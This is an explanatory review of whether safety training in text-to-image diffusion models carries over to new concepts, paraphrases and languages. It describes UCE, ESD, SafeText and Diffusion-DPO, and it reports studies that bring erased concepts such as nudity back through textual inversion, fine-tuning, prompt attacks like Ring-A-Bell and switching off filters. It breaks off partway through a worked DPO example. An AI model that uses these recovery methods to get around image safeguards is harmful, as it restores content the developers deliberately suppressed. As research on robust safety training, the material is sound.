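# Does safety training in image generators carry over to new concepts, rewordings and languages?

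## How image generators are trained to be safe, and what generalization means

A text-to-image generator is a model that produces a picture from a written prompt. The developers of some generators, such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Z-Image, have published the weights, which are the learned numbers that determine what the model draws. These generators learn from enormous collections of captioned pictures from the web. The collections include pornography and gore, so the finished generator can draw those too. Developers can try to remove this material before training, but Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) judge in *AlignGuard* that full control over data on that scale is nearly impossible. Most safety work therefore starts with a finished generator. A developer lists things it should not draw and adjusts the weights until prompts for those things stop producing them.

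Any such list is short compared with what people can ask for. This is true even of the AlignGuard list, which has 723 harmful concepts, about seven times as many as earlier methods could handle. The training prompts are also mostly English. Generalization here means that the suppression carries over to requests that were not in the training data. How far it carries over may well depend on where in the generator the suppression happens. Following one prompt from text to image helps show the possible places.

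### From prompt to picture

Most of the safety research uses the Stable Diffusion 1 family of image generators, which turn a prompt such as "a cat asleep on a windowsill" into an image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design.

The generator's text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector called an embedding. The developers' model card, CompVis' *stable diffusion v1 1*, lists the encoder as CLIP ViT-L/14 and the model's language as English. OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with captions. CLIP processes text from left to right, so each embedding reflects only its own token and the ones before it, as Zhou, Wang and colleagues show in *Uni-AdaVD* (2026). In the prompt "a cat on a windowsill", the embedding for "cat" contains nothing about the windowsill,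 while the embedding for the marker that ends the prompt reflects the whole phrase.

Next the generator fills a small grid with random numbers. The grid is a compressed stand-in for a picture, known as a latent, and computing on it is much cheaper than computing on pixels. A network, in this family a U-Net, takes the grid and estimates which part of it is noise. The prompt comes in through cross-attention, the layers through which the embeddings steer the forming image. Every position in the grid yields a query vector, and every token in the prompt yields a key and a value, which the network gets by multiplying the embedding by two learned matrices. With the queries, keys and values stacked into Q, K and V, the layer computes

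$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where d is the length of the vectors. The better a position's query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value flows into that position. A patch that is turning into fur takes a good deal from "cat" and little from "windowsill". It is the values that carry most of the information about what the thing is. Zhou and colleagues swapped vectors between a cat prompt and a dog prompt in FLUX, a newer generator: exchanging the values changed the animal, and exchanging the keys changed rather little.

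The generator then removes some of the estimated noise and repeats the step. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), whose *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* first produced high-quality pictures with this method, used 1,000 steps. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Erase*, need only nine with the recent Z-Image Turbo. After the last step, a decoder turns the latent into the pixels of the cat picture in a single pass.

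The network learns to do this from one exercise, repeated a very large number of times. Take a captioned picture, compress it to a latent $z_0$, pick a noise level $t$ at random, and mix in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ runs from nearly 1, where the picture is almost clean, down to nearly 0, where almost nothing but noise remains. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy latent, the noise level and the caption's embeddings $\tau(y)$, and has to work out which noise went in. The loss is the squared error of its estimate, averaged over pictures, noise levels and draws of noise:

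$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))\rVert^2\right]$$

Ho and colleagues introduced this loss without the caption, and Rombach and colleagues added the caption. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) compares the network to a "noise detective", which is about right. When the noise is heavy, the picture is nearly invisible and the caption is the best clue to what lies underneath, so the network comes to depend on the words. The loss is also simpler than theory prescribes. Ho and colleagues tried the theoretically proper version, which weights the noise levels differently, but it scored 13.51 on FID, against 3.17 for the simpler loss. FID measures distance from real pictures, so lower is better. Newer generators such as FLUX predict a slightly different quantity, the velocity from noise towards picture, but they use the prompt in the same way.

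This loss has no term for harm, so a captioned picture of a beating counts as much as one of a cat. Safety training comes afterwards and mostly takes two forms. In concept erasure, a developer edits or fine-tunes the generator so that it no longer draws a named concept. In preference optimization, a developer trains it on pairs of outputs, one of which is marked as better.

### Where the safety sits

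A developer can put the suppression in the text encoder, the cross-attention weights, the rest of the image network, or a filter outside the generator.

Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, change only the text encoder. They first tested an existing method, Diff-QuickFix, which edits a single matrix in the first block of CLIP. On 931 prompts from I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, it cut the unsafe rate (the share of images that a detector or a human judges harmful) from 24.81% to 7.09%. A more forceful variant cut the rate to 0.75% but badly damaged the generator, lowering the CLIP score, which measures how well images match ordinary captions, from 0.310 to 0.187. Lee and colleagues attribute the damage to editing the early layers, which hold raw features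 that many concepts share, whereas nudity emerges from a combination of cues such as posture and bare skin. Their own method still changes only the first block, but it sets the training target at the last block, where the full meaning has formed. The altered encoder then works inside FLUX without further training, which is convenient but leaves the image network itself unchanged.

Many methods instead change the cross-attention weights, the matrices that turn prompt embeddings into keys and values. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) computes replacements for these matrices from a formula, without a training loop. Because such an edit acts on embeddings, it suppresses concepts only through the prompt.

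The rest of the image network includes self-attention layers, in which parts of the picture exchange information and the prompt has no direct role. *ForceForget* (2026) describes earlier work that used images to regulate these layers. It argues that this approach may spoil harmless pictures of people and requires extra harmless images as a reference. Liu and colleagues also use images in AlignGuard. They pair a harmful picture with a similar safe one and store what the generator learns in LoRAs, small add-on matrices that a developer can merge into the weights.

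Researchers disagree on how to classify some of these methods. Lee and colleagues call UCE "training-free", while Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, class it as unlearning in the parameters. Both are reasonable, since UCE changes the weights without training them. For generalization, the label matters less than where in the system a method intervenes.

A filter is a separate classifier that blocks prompts or finished images. CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, the public file list of Stable Diffusion 1.4, has a "safety_checker" folder alongside the "text_encoder" and "unet" folders. Removing the filter doesn't change the images the model generates. Liu and colleagues object to filters in general because anyone can switch them off once the weights are public.

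Only changes to the encoder, the cross-attention weights or the rest of the image network count as trained-in safety, because only those change what the generator's weights produce. A filter only controls whether the user sees the result, so a finding about a filter doesn't show whether safety was trained into the weights. Suppose an online service blocks cats, and a request for a cat in Spanish returns nothing. The weights may no longer draw cats in any language, or they may still draw them and a filter that handles Spanish may have blocked the image. If the request does produce a cat, both the filter and the weights have failed to prevent it, but a user can't learn anything about the weights from blocked requests, however many there are. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, switched off all external safety mechanisms before comparing seven generators,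 so that they measured only the models themselves.

Some methods fall between changing a generator's weights and adding a filter. Uni-AdaVD, the method of Zhou and colleagues, leaves the weights unchanged and, while the generator runs, removes the part of each value vector that points towards an unwanted concept. Like a filter, such steering is not trained-in safety, because the generator has learned nothing, though it can show how a concept enters the picture. Jiang and colleagues tried the crudest version on Z-Image Turbo by finding the offending token in the prompt and setting its attention to zero. On 285 test prompts for nudity, this lowered the success rate from 83.15% to 21.75%. But the generator could still draw nudity, and under Ring-A-Bell, an automated attack that alters the prompts, the rate went back up to 82.81%.

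Safety stored in a generator's weights is not necessarily permanent. When Alam and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained generators on harmless data unrelated to the suppressed concepts, the safety training often failed.

### Older, newer and unified generators

Everything so far describes the older design, a CLIP encoder feeding a U-Net through cross-attention. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 both have it.

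Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX replace the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture behind language models, and add a larger language encoder, T5, alongside CLIP. T5 reads in both directions, so the meaning of a prompt spreads over all its tokens. Zhou and colleagues tested how this affects individual concepts by blanking the value vectors of selected tokens. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, blanking the content words removed Snoopy but was less effective for nudity. Blanking the end-of-prompt marker, where CLIP accumulates the meaning of the whole text, removed nudity more readily. In FLUX, neither method worked reliably. These results count against treating safety training as the deletion of a word, since even in Stable Diffusion 1.4 nudity was not attached to one word.

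Z-Image has no separate cross-attention. Text and image tokens form a single sequence and pass through the same weights. Jiang and colleagues found that the standard fine-tuning methods for erasure reduced its output to noise, because an update that suppresses a word also changes the weights that generate the image. Their solution applies the update only to the text tokens and freezes the image path. On 4,703 prompts from I2P, nudity detections fell from 649 to 161 and violence detections from 1,086 to 324, while ordinary images remained almost as good as before. The drawback is that, by design, the method suppresses concepts only by changing how the model processes the prompt.

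Unified multimodal models read both language and images and also generate images, and they are usually built on a language model. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) describes how one of them, Janus-Pro, generates an image. A single shared transformer produces a grid of 24 × 24 = 576 tokens one after another, each from a codebook of 16,384, and a decoder then turns them into pixels. The model is trained to predict the next token rather than noise, so erasure methods that work on noise prediction don't apply. Researchers have had to build separate methods for these models, such as *Obliviate* (2026).

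These models also understand prompts better, which complicates safety comparisons. Leng and colleagues took 50 prompts with convoluted wording from the forum 4chan and wrote a harmless version of each. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged pictures, such as garbled text or meaningless pixels, for 80.0% of the unsafe prompts and 75.5% of the harmless ones. None of the five unified models exceeded 5.5% on either set. The safety classifier labeled 99.4% of the damaged pictures from unsafe prompts as safe. A generator can therefore look safe because it lacks competence, meaning the ability, before any safety training, to draw what a prompt describes in a given language or wording.

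The published experiments rely heavily on the old design. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) calls Stable Diffusion 1.4 the most widely used generator in earlier erasure studies. The methods that Alam and colleagues compare all started out on version 1.5. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) still uses version 1.4, comparing its method with 15 others there and with 11 on Stable Diffusion 3.

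Some studies do cover newer generators, but not many. Alam and colleagues repeated part of their work on SDXL (a larger U-Net model), Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3, and FLUX, and saw the same kinds of failure. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) includes SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) compares eight other erasure methods on FLUX.1-dev, some of which first had to be adapted from older generators. Jiang and colleagues ran their main tests on Z-Image Turbo and further tests on HunyuanImage-3.0, the only public generators they knew of with the single-sequence design. Zhou and colleagues include generators that work token by token. Most of these studies test whether a named concept disappears and stays gone under attack, which is a narrower question than how far the suppression spreads.

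All of these models have downloadable weights. An outsider probably couldn't include closed commercial generators, because measuring trained-in safety requires comparing a generator before and after its safety training, with the filters off. Paying customers can't access either version without filters.

### Four kinds of change, three views

To see what it can mean for safety training to generalize beyond its examples, suppose a developer wants a generator never to draw cats of any size, and trains it on English prompts for house cats, lions and tigers.

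A lynx is a new concept. It belongs to the unwanted category, but neither the word nor the animal appeared in training. If the developer left it out on purpose, to use it only for testing, it is a held-out concept. A dog resembles a cat, but the generator should still draw dogs, and if it stops doing so, the training has damaged the generator.

A paraphrase, such as "a small whiskered pet that purrs", uses new words to ask for a picture that the training covered. Paraphrases range from plain synonyms to descriptions that avoid every word on the list.

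"Un gato dormido en el sofá" puts the request in Spanish, and "a gato asleep on the sofa" is a code-mixed prompt, meaning it combines two languages. Both still describe the same picture, but the text encoder has to process different words and may have been trained on very little Spanish. If the generator fails to draw the cat, the cause may be the encoder's poor Spanish rather than safety training.

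Finally, the user can supply an image, such as a photograph of a cat, with the instruction to put this animal on a beach. The text then contains no word for cat in any language. The generator may start from a noisy version of the photograph instead of pure noise, or a separate image encoder may process the photograph. In either case, the information about the cat need not pass through the text encoder, so an edit made only to that encoder has no obvious way to act on it.

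There are three competing views of what happens in these cases. The first is that learned safety follows the words of the prompt, so it weakens as a request moves away from the wording in the training set, even when the picture is the same. The second is that training on images can teach the generator the visual harm itself, whatever words or inputs lead to it. The third is that suppression cannot cover a whole harm without also damaging the generator's ability to draw harmless things that resemble it, so a generator that refuses to draw a lynx will tend to lose the ability to draw a dog.

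## The view that learned safety follows the words of the prompt

The case for this view rests mostly on how the generators work. In the older generators, a prompt affects the picture only through embeddings, and many safety methods change how the model processes the embedding of one particular word. The model therefore handles a request that avoids that word much as it did before. For one common kind of edit, researchers can calculate how much the handling of such a request changes.

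Two methods from 2023 are good examples of how this works. Newer methods have surpassed them, but researchers still use these two for comparison, and much of the evidence about what safety training fails to remove comes from testing them.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs no pictures and no data beyond the name of the unwanted concept. The aim is to make an image less likely the more strongly the original generator associates it with that name, c:

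$$P_{\text{new}}(x)\propto\frac{P_{\text{old}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The number η sets the strength of the erasure. By Bayes' rule, P(c|x) is proportional to P(x|c)/P(x), so taking the logarithm turns the division into a subtraction. A diffusion network's noise estimate is, up to a scaling factor, the gradient of such a log probability. The aim therefore becomes a target for the noise estimate, where ∅ stands for an empty prompt:

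$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(z_t,t,c)\leftarrow\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

In each training step, ESD has the generator make a half-finished picture from the prompt "nudity". A frozen copy of the original generator estimates the noise in this picture twice, with the prompt and without it. The difference between the two estimates is the word's contribution. ESD subtracts η times this contribution from the estimate without the prompt, and trains the generator to match the result when it is given "nudity". Training takes 1,000 steps.

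Only one prompt appears in this loss. The effect on all other prompts depends on which weights the training changes, and Gandikota and colleagues offer two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, which they describe as a "gateway to the prompt". ESD-u changes all the other weights in the U-Net. Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-x removed it from pictures whose prompts named him and left other painters' styles almost intact. ESD-u also removed traces of Van Gogh from the work of other artists.

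Gandikota and colleagues chose ESD-u for nudity because they wanted the suppression to hold when the prompt doesn't mention it. On the 4,703 prompts of I2P, many of which don't, the number of images with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134. That 83% reduction came from training on a single word, which is evidence against the view that learned safety always stays with the word. They also report that erasing a concept by a generic name can erase its synonyms. But erasure was sometimes incomplete even for the name itself. Erasing "church" with ESD-u removed the crosses but left the buildings, and a classifier still recognized a church in 54.2% of the pictures, down from 73.8%.

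### What a closed-form edit does to other prompts

The mechanical argument is clearest for Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, built for removing many concepts at once. For each matrix that turns prompt embeddings into keys or values, UCE looks for a new version W that sends the embedding of an unwanted concept to the place where the old matrix sent a replacement. For an artist's name the replacement may be "art", and for "nudity" it is the empty prompt. With E as the set of concepts to erase and P as the set to preserve, UCE minimizes

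$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-W_{\text{old}}c_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

An earlier method, TIME, had a plain penalty on changing the matrix in place of the second sum. With a single erased concept c, that version is simple enough to solve by hand:

$$\min_W\ \lVert Wc-W_{\text{old}}c^*\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

Write Δ for the change W − W_old, and r for W_old(c* − c), the shift that would carry the erased word all the way to its replacement. The quantity to minimize is then ‖Δc − r‖² + λ‖Δ‖². Setting its derivative to zero gives

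$$(\Delta c-r)c^{T}+\lambda\Delta=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\Delta=\frac{r\,c^{T}}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda}$$

Now take any other prompt embedding p. The edit changes its output by

$$\Delta p=W_{\text{old}}(c^*-c)\,\frac{c\cdot p}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda}$$

The change has the same direction for every prompt and varies only in size. For embeddings of equal length, the size depends on the cosine between p and c, which measures how closely their directions match.

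Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and λ is 0.25. The erased word has a cosine of 1 with itself, so its output moves 1/1.25 = 80% of the way to the replacement. A phrase with a cosine of 0.6 with the erased word shifts by 48% of that full distance, and one with a cosine of 0.1 shifts by 8%. The edit therefore hardly affects the last phrase, even if it asks for the same harmful picture.

The phrase with a cosine of 0.6 deserves a closer look. Its embedding consists of 0.6 parts of the erased direction c and 0.8 parts of some perpendicular direction u. After the edit its output is

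$$0.12\,W_{\text{old}}c+0.48\,W_{\text{old}}c^*+0.8\,W_{\text{old}}u$$

The edit replaces 80% of whatever share of c a prompt contains and leaves the rest alone. It works on a paraphrase if the harm comes from that share, but does nothing about harm that comes from u, and the formula doesn't show which is the case. The edit also shifts a harmless phrase with the same cosine by exactly as much, which is relevant to the view that suppression must damage whatever resembles the harm.

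This calculation is simplified. A real prompt has several tokens, each with its own key and value, and UCE aligns only the last token of an erased phrase with the last token of its replacement. In CLIP, a word's embedding also depends on the words before it, so its cosine can change from one sentence to another. The edit also changes the keys, in many layers, and a 48% shift in a value vector doesn't mean 48% less nudity in the picture. Preservation terms make the product c·p give more weight to directions that the preserved concepts rarely use, so prompts close to a preserved concept shift less than the simple formula predicts.

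Despite all these complications, the edit responds to embeddings, so "words" is slightly too narrow a term. CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions, so different phrases for the same sight may well have similar embeddings. If they do, a UCE edit would also affect phrases that nobody listed.

The measurements partly support this view. Gandikota and colleagues found that redirecting "nudity" to the empty prompt cut nudity detections on I2P by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u. (ESD-u scored 83% in the earlier paper, so these figures are comparable only with each other.) The first method edits cross-attention and ESD-u edits the other layers, so this is the order one would expect if edits to cross-attention depend more on the prompt. But when they combined the nudity edit with edits for artistic styles and professions, the reduction rose to 58%, so some of the effect may have little to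 do with the word "nudity".

Listing more words is an obvious fix, but a long list can badly degrade ordinary pictures. UCE could erase up to 100 artists with little loss of quality, but erasing 500 raised the FID (higher is worse) from 14.49 to 72.40.

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses UCE as a baseline because it works on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. *Empty SPACE* (2026) develops UCE into an iterative edit that changes only a sparse set of weights. UCE's derivation does not apply unchanged to generators without separate cross-attention, such as Z-Image.

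### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

A generator that no longer draws a church on request may have lost the ability to draw churches, or it may still be able to draw them but no longer do so in response to the word "church". The pictures look the same either way. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) describe these possibilities as two models of erasure in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* In guidance-based avoidance, the edit disrupts the process that leads from the prompt to the concept, but the generator can still draw it. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the generator unlikely to draw the concept, whatever the input.

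To tell them apart, Lu and colleagues erased ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, then tried to bring them back. Besides UCE and the two versions of ESD, they tested RECE, which repeats a closed-form edit on embeddings that still produce the concept, and STEREO, which searches for prompts that defeat the erasure and then trains against them. The other two methods lower the concept's likelihood more directly. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at generating the concept, while the task-vector method first trains it to get better and then moves the weights in the opposite direction.

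One probe, textual inversion, leaves the weights unchanged and searches for an input embedding that makes the generator draw the concept. In another, the original generator runs the first five of 50 denoising steps and the erased generator finishes the picture. A third adds extra noise during generation so that the process explores a wider range of images. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the erased concept and, in the last column, its accuracy on unrelated concepts.

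| Method | Ordinary prompt | Textual inversion | Finishing a started picture | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
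| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods look successful on ordinary prompts. Under textual inversion, their results range from 0.6% to 71.2%, and the three methods that edit only cross-attention do worst. This is probably the study's best support for the word-based view, because textual inversion changes only the input and leaves the weights fixed. It isn't conclusive, since the search produces a vector that may not correspond to any phrase a person would type.

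In the added-noise test, by contrast, the concept returns in 21.9% of cases for UCE even though the prompt still contains the erased name, so this result is not evidence about the effect of wording. Lu and colleagues kept the best of several attempts for each picture, so the rates somewhat overstate the probe's success.

Lu and colleagues also tracked what each generator produced as the erasure grew stronger. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the erased concept tended to turn into one consistent neighboring concept. With ESD, the replacements varied and were closer to what the generator produces with no prompt, as expected if the word no longer guided it. Lu and colleagues therefore class UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u as avoidance. Unlike the other two, ESD-u leaves the cross-attention weights untouched and changes the image layers instead, so avoiding a concept is evidently different from depending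 on its name.

The methods do not always fit these categories. STEREO, which resists textual inversion, drew the concept in 21.2% of cases when the original generator had done ten steps instead of five. In a further test, the generators filled in a masked part of a picture. Classifier accuracy was similar across the methods (61.7% to 69.1%), which is unsurprising because the classifier also saw the unmasked part. None of the 13 concepts was harmful, and Lu and colleagues leave abstract concepts such as violence to other researchers.

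### Concepts that return after further training

Another way to look for a surviving ability is to train the generator a little more. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) used ESD and UCE to erase ten objects and five artistic styles, then fine-tuned the generators on the erased concepts for 200 to 500 steps. Fine-tuning on "cassette player", the only concept they timed, took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card.

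The original generator drew recognizable objects 74.88% of the time. ESD reduced this to 0.48%, and fine-tuning with a reversed version of ESD's own objective brought it back to 76.68%. Fine-tuning with DreamBooth, a standard technique for teaching a generator a new subject from a few pictures, restored it to 46.98%. UCE reduced the original rate to 11.24%, and the two kinds of fine-tuning raised it to 48.80% and 58.25%. The paper's text gives 59.03% instead of 48.80%, but the results for the ten objects average to the lower figure. Liu and Zhang conclude that the methods suppress concepts superficially and leave the underlying representations largely intact.

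That may be right, but their experiment can't establish it. DreamBooth is designed to teach generators to draw new things. To show that a church came back because the ability had survived, Liu and Zhang would have needed to give the same pictures to a generator that had never trained on churches and find that it learned more slowly, but they have no such control. Some of their results look like new learning. After DreamBooth, the ESD generator's similarity to Caravaggio's style was 0.971, compared with only 0.226 for the original generator. The reversed-ESD result is also ambiguous. The notation doesn't make clear whether the training target came from the erased generator or from the original, and if it came from the original, the experiment simply taught the concept again.

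Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, have better evidence, because their fine-tuning data did not contain the suppressed concept. They took generators with nudity suppressed and fine-tuned them on three sets of cartoon-style pictures, based on Pokémon, Naruto and the image site Danbooru, after checking by hand that none showed exposed body parts. Before fine-tuning, the ESD generator produced exposed body parts for 11.5% of the test prompts. This rose to 17.8% after fine-tuning on the Pokémon set, 24.3% on the Naruto set and 40.0% on the Danbooru set, whose pictures are closest to the border between safe and unsafe.

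They also fine-tuned the original generator on the same pictures, and its rate fell slightly, from 56.5% to an average of 50.8%, so the cartoons alone don't explain the rise. The relative reduction is one minus the ratio of the unsafe rate with safety training to the rate without it. For ESD, it drops from 80% before fine-tuning to 46% after, so harmless training undid much of the suppression. The unsafe rate didn't rise when the safety training had changed the full weights and the later fine-tuning on Pokémon only added a LoRA. In that case, it went from 9.20% to 8.92%.

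Nudity returned early in the fine-tuning, before the generator had picked up the cartoon style, as though the training first cancelled the safety edit. Kim and colleagues then subtracted the fine-tuning weights from the original generator, and it drew somewhat less nudity even for prompts that asked for it. The harmless training seems to have stored something like the reverse of the safety edit. To avoid this, they keep the safety training in a detachable LoRA, remove it during fine-tuning and put it back afterwards. The rate then rises from 4.5% to only 6.1% on average, compared with 17.1% when the LoRA stays attached during fine-tuning.

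### From surviving ability to dependence on words

The return of a suppressed concept shows that the generator kept the ability to draw it, or could at least relearn it easily. Advocates of the word-based view can't conclude from this that safety training blocked only the route from the words to the picture, because the concept's return doesn't reveal what triggered the suppression while it worked.

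A generator could suppress bare skin whatever the wording or language of the prompt and still be able to draw it. Its image layers would steer away from bare skin, but a few hundred steps of fine-tuning might cancel that steering. ESD-u comes fairly close to this. It works through the image layers and reduced nudity for many prompts that didn't name it, but its erased objects still came back in about a third of the textual-inversion tests.

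Kim and colleagues used the same prompts to take measurements before and after fine-tuning. Some prompts named the unwanted content explicitly and repeatedly, and others only hinted at it. Only the weights changed between the two measurements, so a difference between them can't be due to rewording.

Showing that learned safety depends on a prompt's wording requires a different kind of evidence, from tests that change the wording while keeping the weights and the requested picture the same. The generator must also have been able to draw the picture from each wording before its safety training. Textual inversion keeps the weights the same, though it uses artificial inputs. Fine-tuning experiments don't meet the requirement because they change the weights.

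### Safety in the text encoder alone

There is one type of method for which the word-based view is true by construction. Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, retrain the text encoder and leave the image network exactly as it was. Their training data consist of 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts from Civitai, a site where people share prompts and images, and include no pictures. With τ as the original encoder and τ_s as the retrained one, the training minimizes

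$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\lVert\tau_s(p)-\tau(p)\rVert+0.2\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}\left|\cos(\tau_s(p),\tau(p))\right|$$

The first term keeps the embeddings of safe prompts where they were. The second rotates the embedding of each unsafe prompt until it is at right angles to its original direction. Hu and colleagues chose to change the embeddings' direction after a separate experiment in which they altered embeddings by a fixed amount. Rotating the embeddings removed 99.3% of the exposed body parts from the resulting pictures, while lengthening them removed 35.7%.

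SafeText leaves the image network unchanged, so the network keeps all of its ability and all of the safety works through text. Such safety can still work on unfamiliar prompts, so the word-based view does not imply that it must be brittle. On four collections of unsafe prompts, written by people or generated as captions by software, SafeText removed 98.7% to 99.4% of exposed body parts, compared with 79.6% to 86.7% for ESD. It also changed pictures from safe prompts less than any of the six methods in the comparison, and it removed at least 90.2% of exposed body parts on five other generators.

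The comparison is not quite even, because SafeText learned from 30,000 unsafe prompts, whereas ESD's nudity training uses one word. One of the four test collections came from the same site as SafeText's training data. Hu and colleagues also tried three automated attacks, and SafeText's removal rate was at least 98.4% under each. But two of these attacks search for prompts using a stand-in text encoder, so they do not adapt to the retrained one. Every test concerned sexual content, the only harm SafeText was trained on.

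Still, the result shows that safety can depend entirely on text without depending on a short list of words. With enough varied examples, the encoder apparently learned something that unsafe prompts have in common. These tests don't measure whether this extends to a harm missing from the 60,000 prompts, or to a language that hardly occurs among them.

Safety training that uses images can still change only how the generator reads the prompt. In *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, Fuchi and Takagi (2024) used four images of each concept but changed only the text encoder, which took less than ten seconds. Their edited generator drew an ordinary dog when the prompt asked for Snoopy, but the U-Net, the part that draws the image, was unchanged and could still draw Snoopy.

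### If behavior is what matters

Some researchers would say that an ability no ordinary prompt can reach harms nobody, so it does not matter that a researcher can recover it with a specially optimized vector. Fuchi and Takagi redefine erasure as a sharp drop in how well images match the text for a chosen concept, and Hu and colleagues define success as producing no harmful images for unsafe prompts. Both definitions concern the images a model produces from typed prompts.

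This position has considerable merit. Liu and Zhang, by contrast, propose an extremely demanding standard, under which a concept doesn't count as removed if some small change to the weights and the prompt can bring it back. Perhaps no useful generator could meet it, because a short training run may always be enough to make a generator that draws people and skin well draw nudity.

But the behavioral account depends on which requests count as ordinary, and these include prompts that use synonyms or are written in Hindi. A generator that passes on English prompts resembling its training data has met the standard only for those prompts, so anyone who judges safety by behavior has an added reason to test other wordings and languages.

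Further training is also a normal use of image generators. Kim and colleagues point to companies that let customers fine-tune their models, and to hobbyists who only want a new drawing style. Neither group is looking for nudity, but their models may produce it after a few hundred training steps on Pokémon pictures.

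## The view that training on images teaches the harm itself

The basic case for training on images is that people can ask for a picture of a wound in many different ways, but the wounds in the pictures look much alike. Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, point out that after the prompt "nudity" is suppressed, many related words can still produce nude images, and nobody can list all those words in advance. They also argue that training on words leaves the visual concept in the model's weights. If training made the harmful picture unlikely, the wording or language of the request shouldn't matter.

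The design of image generators gives this view some support. The same image layers draw the picture whatever the prompt says. If the picture is going to show a wound, the latent already contains a half-formed one late in the process, and the network only has to finish it. A change that made the network bad at finishing wounds would affect every prompt that leads to one. ESD-u, which trains the image layers, reduced nudity even for prompts that didn't mention it.

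A harmful picture also contains harmless things. Park and colleagues give the example of a nude woman in a forest. A generator that only learns to avoid this picture may also get worse at drawing women and forests. The researchers therefore add a second picture, with the woman and the forest but without the nudity, and train the generator to prefer it to the first.

### How Diffusion-DPO uses a pair of pictures

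Direct preference optimization (DPO) began as a way to train language models on pairs of answers. Diffusion-DPO adapts it to image generators. Each training example has a prompt p, a preferred image x⁺ and a rejected image x⁻.

Park and colleagues set out the derivation. Suppose every image has a hidden reward r, and the chance that a judge prefers x⁺ depends on the difference in reward, where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

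$$P(x^+\succ x^-)=\sigma\big(r(x^+)-r(x^-)\big)$$

The aim is a generator that earns a high reward without moving far from the original, with β as the penalty for moving. The best such generator has a known form, which can be solved for the reward:

$$p^*(x)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},\qquad r(x)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}+\text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for both images, so it cancels in the difference. The generator's own probabilities, compared with those of a frozen copy, then replace a separately trained reward model.

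A diffusion generator can't easily compute the probability of an image, since it would have to add up every path from noise to that image. Diffusion-DPO instead uses the squared denoising error from ordinary training, written here as ℓ, and measures it on both images for the generator and for the frozen copy. A falling error on an image roughly means that the generator has become more likely to draw it. With θ for the generator in training and "ref" for the frozen copy, the loss is

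$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(\ell_\theta(x^+,p)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(x^+,p))-(\ell_\theta(x^-,p)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(x^-,p))\big]\Big)$$

In an example pair with invented numbers and β = 500, the prompt asks for something harmful, so the harmful picture has the lower error at first.

| Image | Error of frozen copy | Error of generator in training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred (safe) | 0.120 | 0.119 | −0.001 |
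| Rejected (harmful) | 0.100 | 0.101 | +0.001 |

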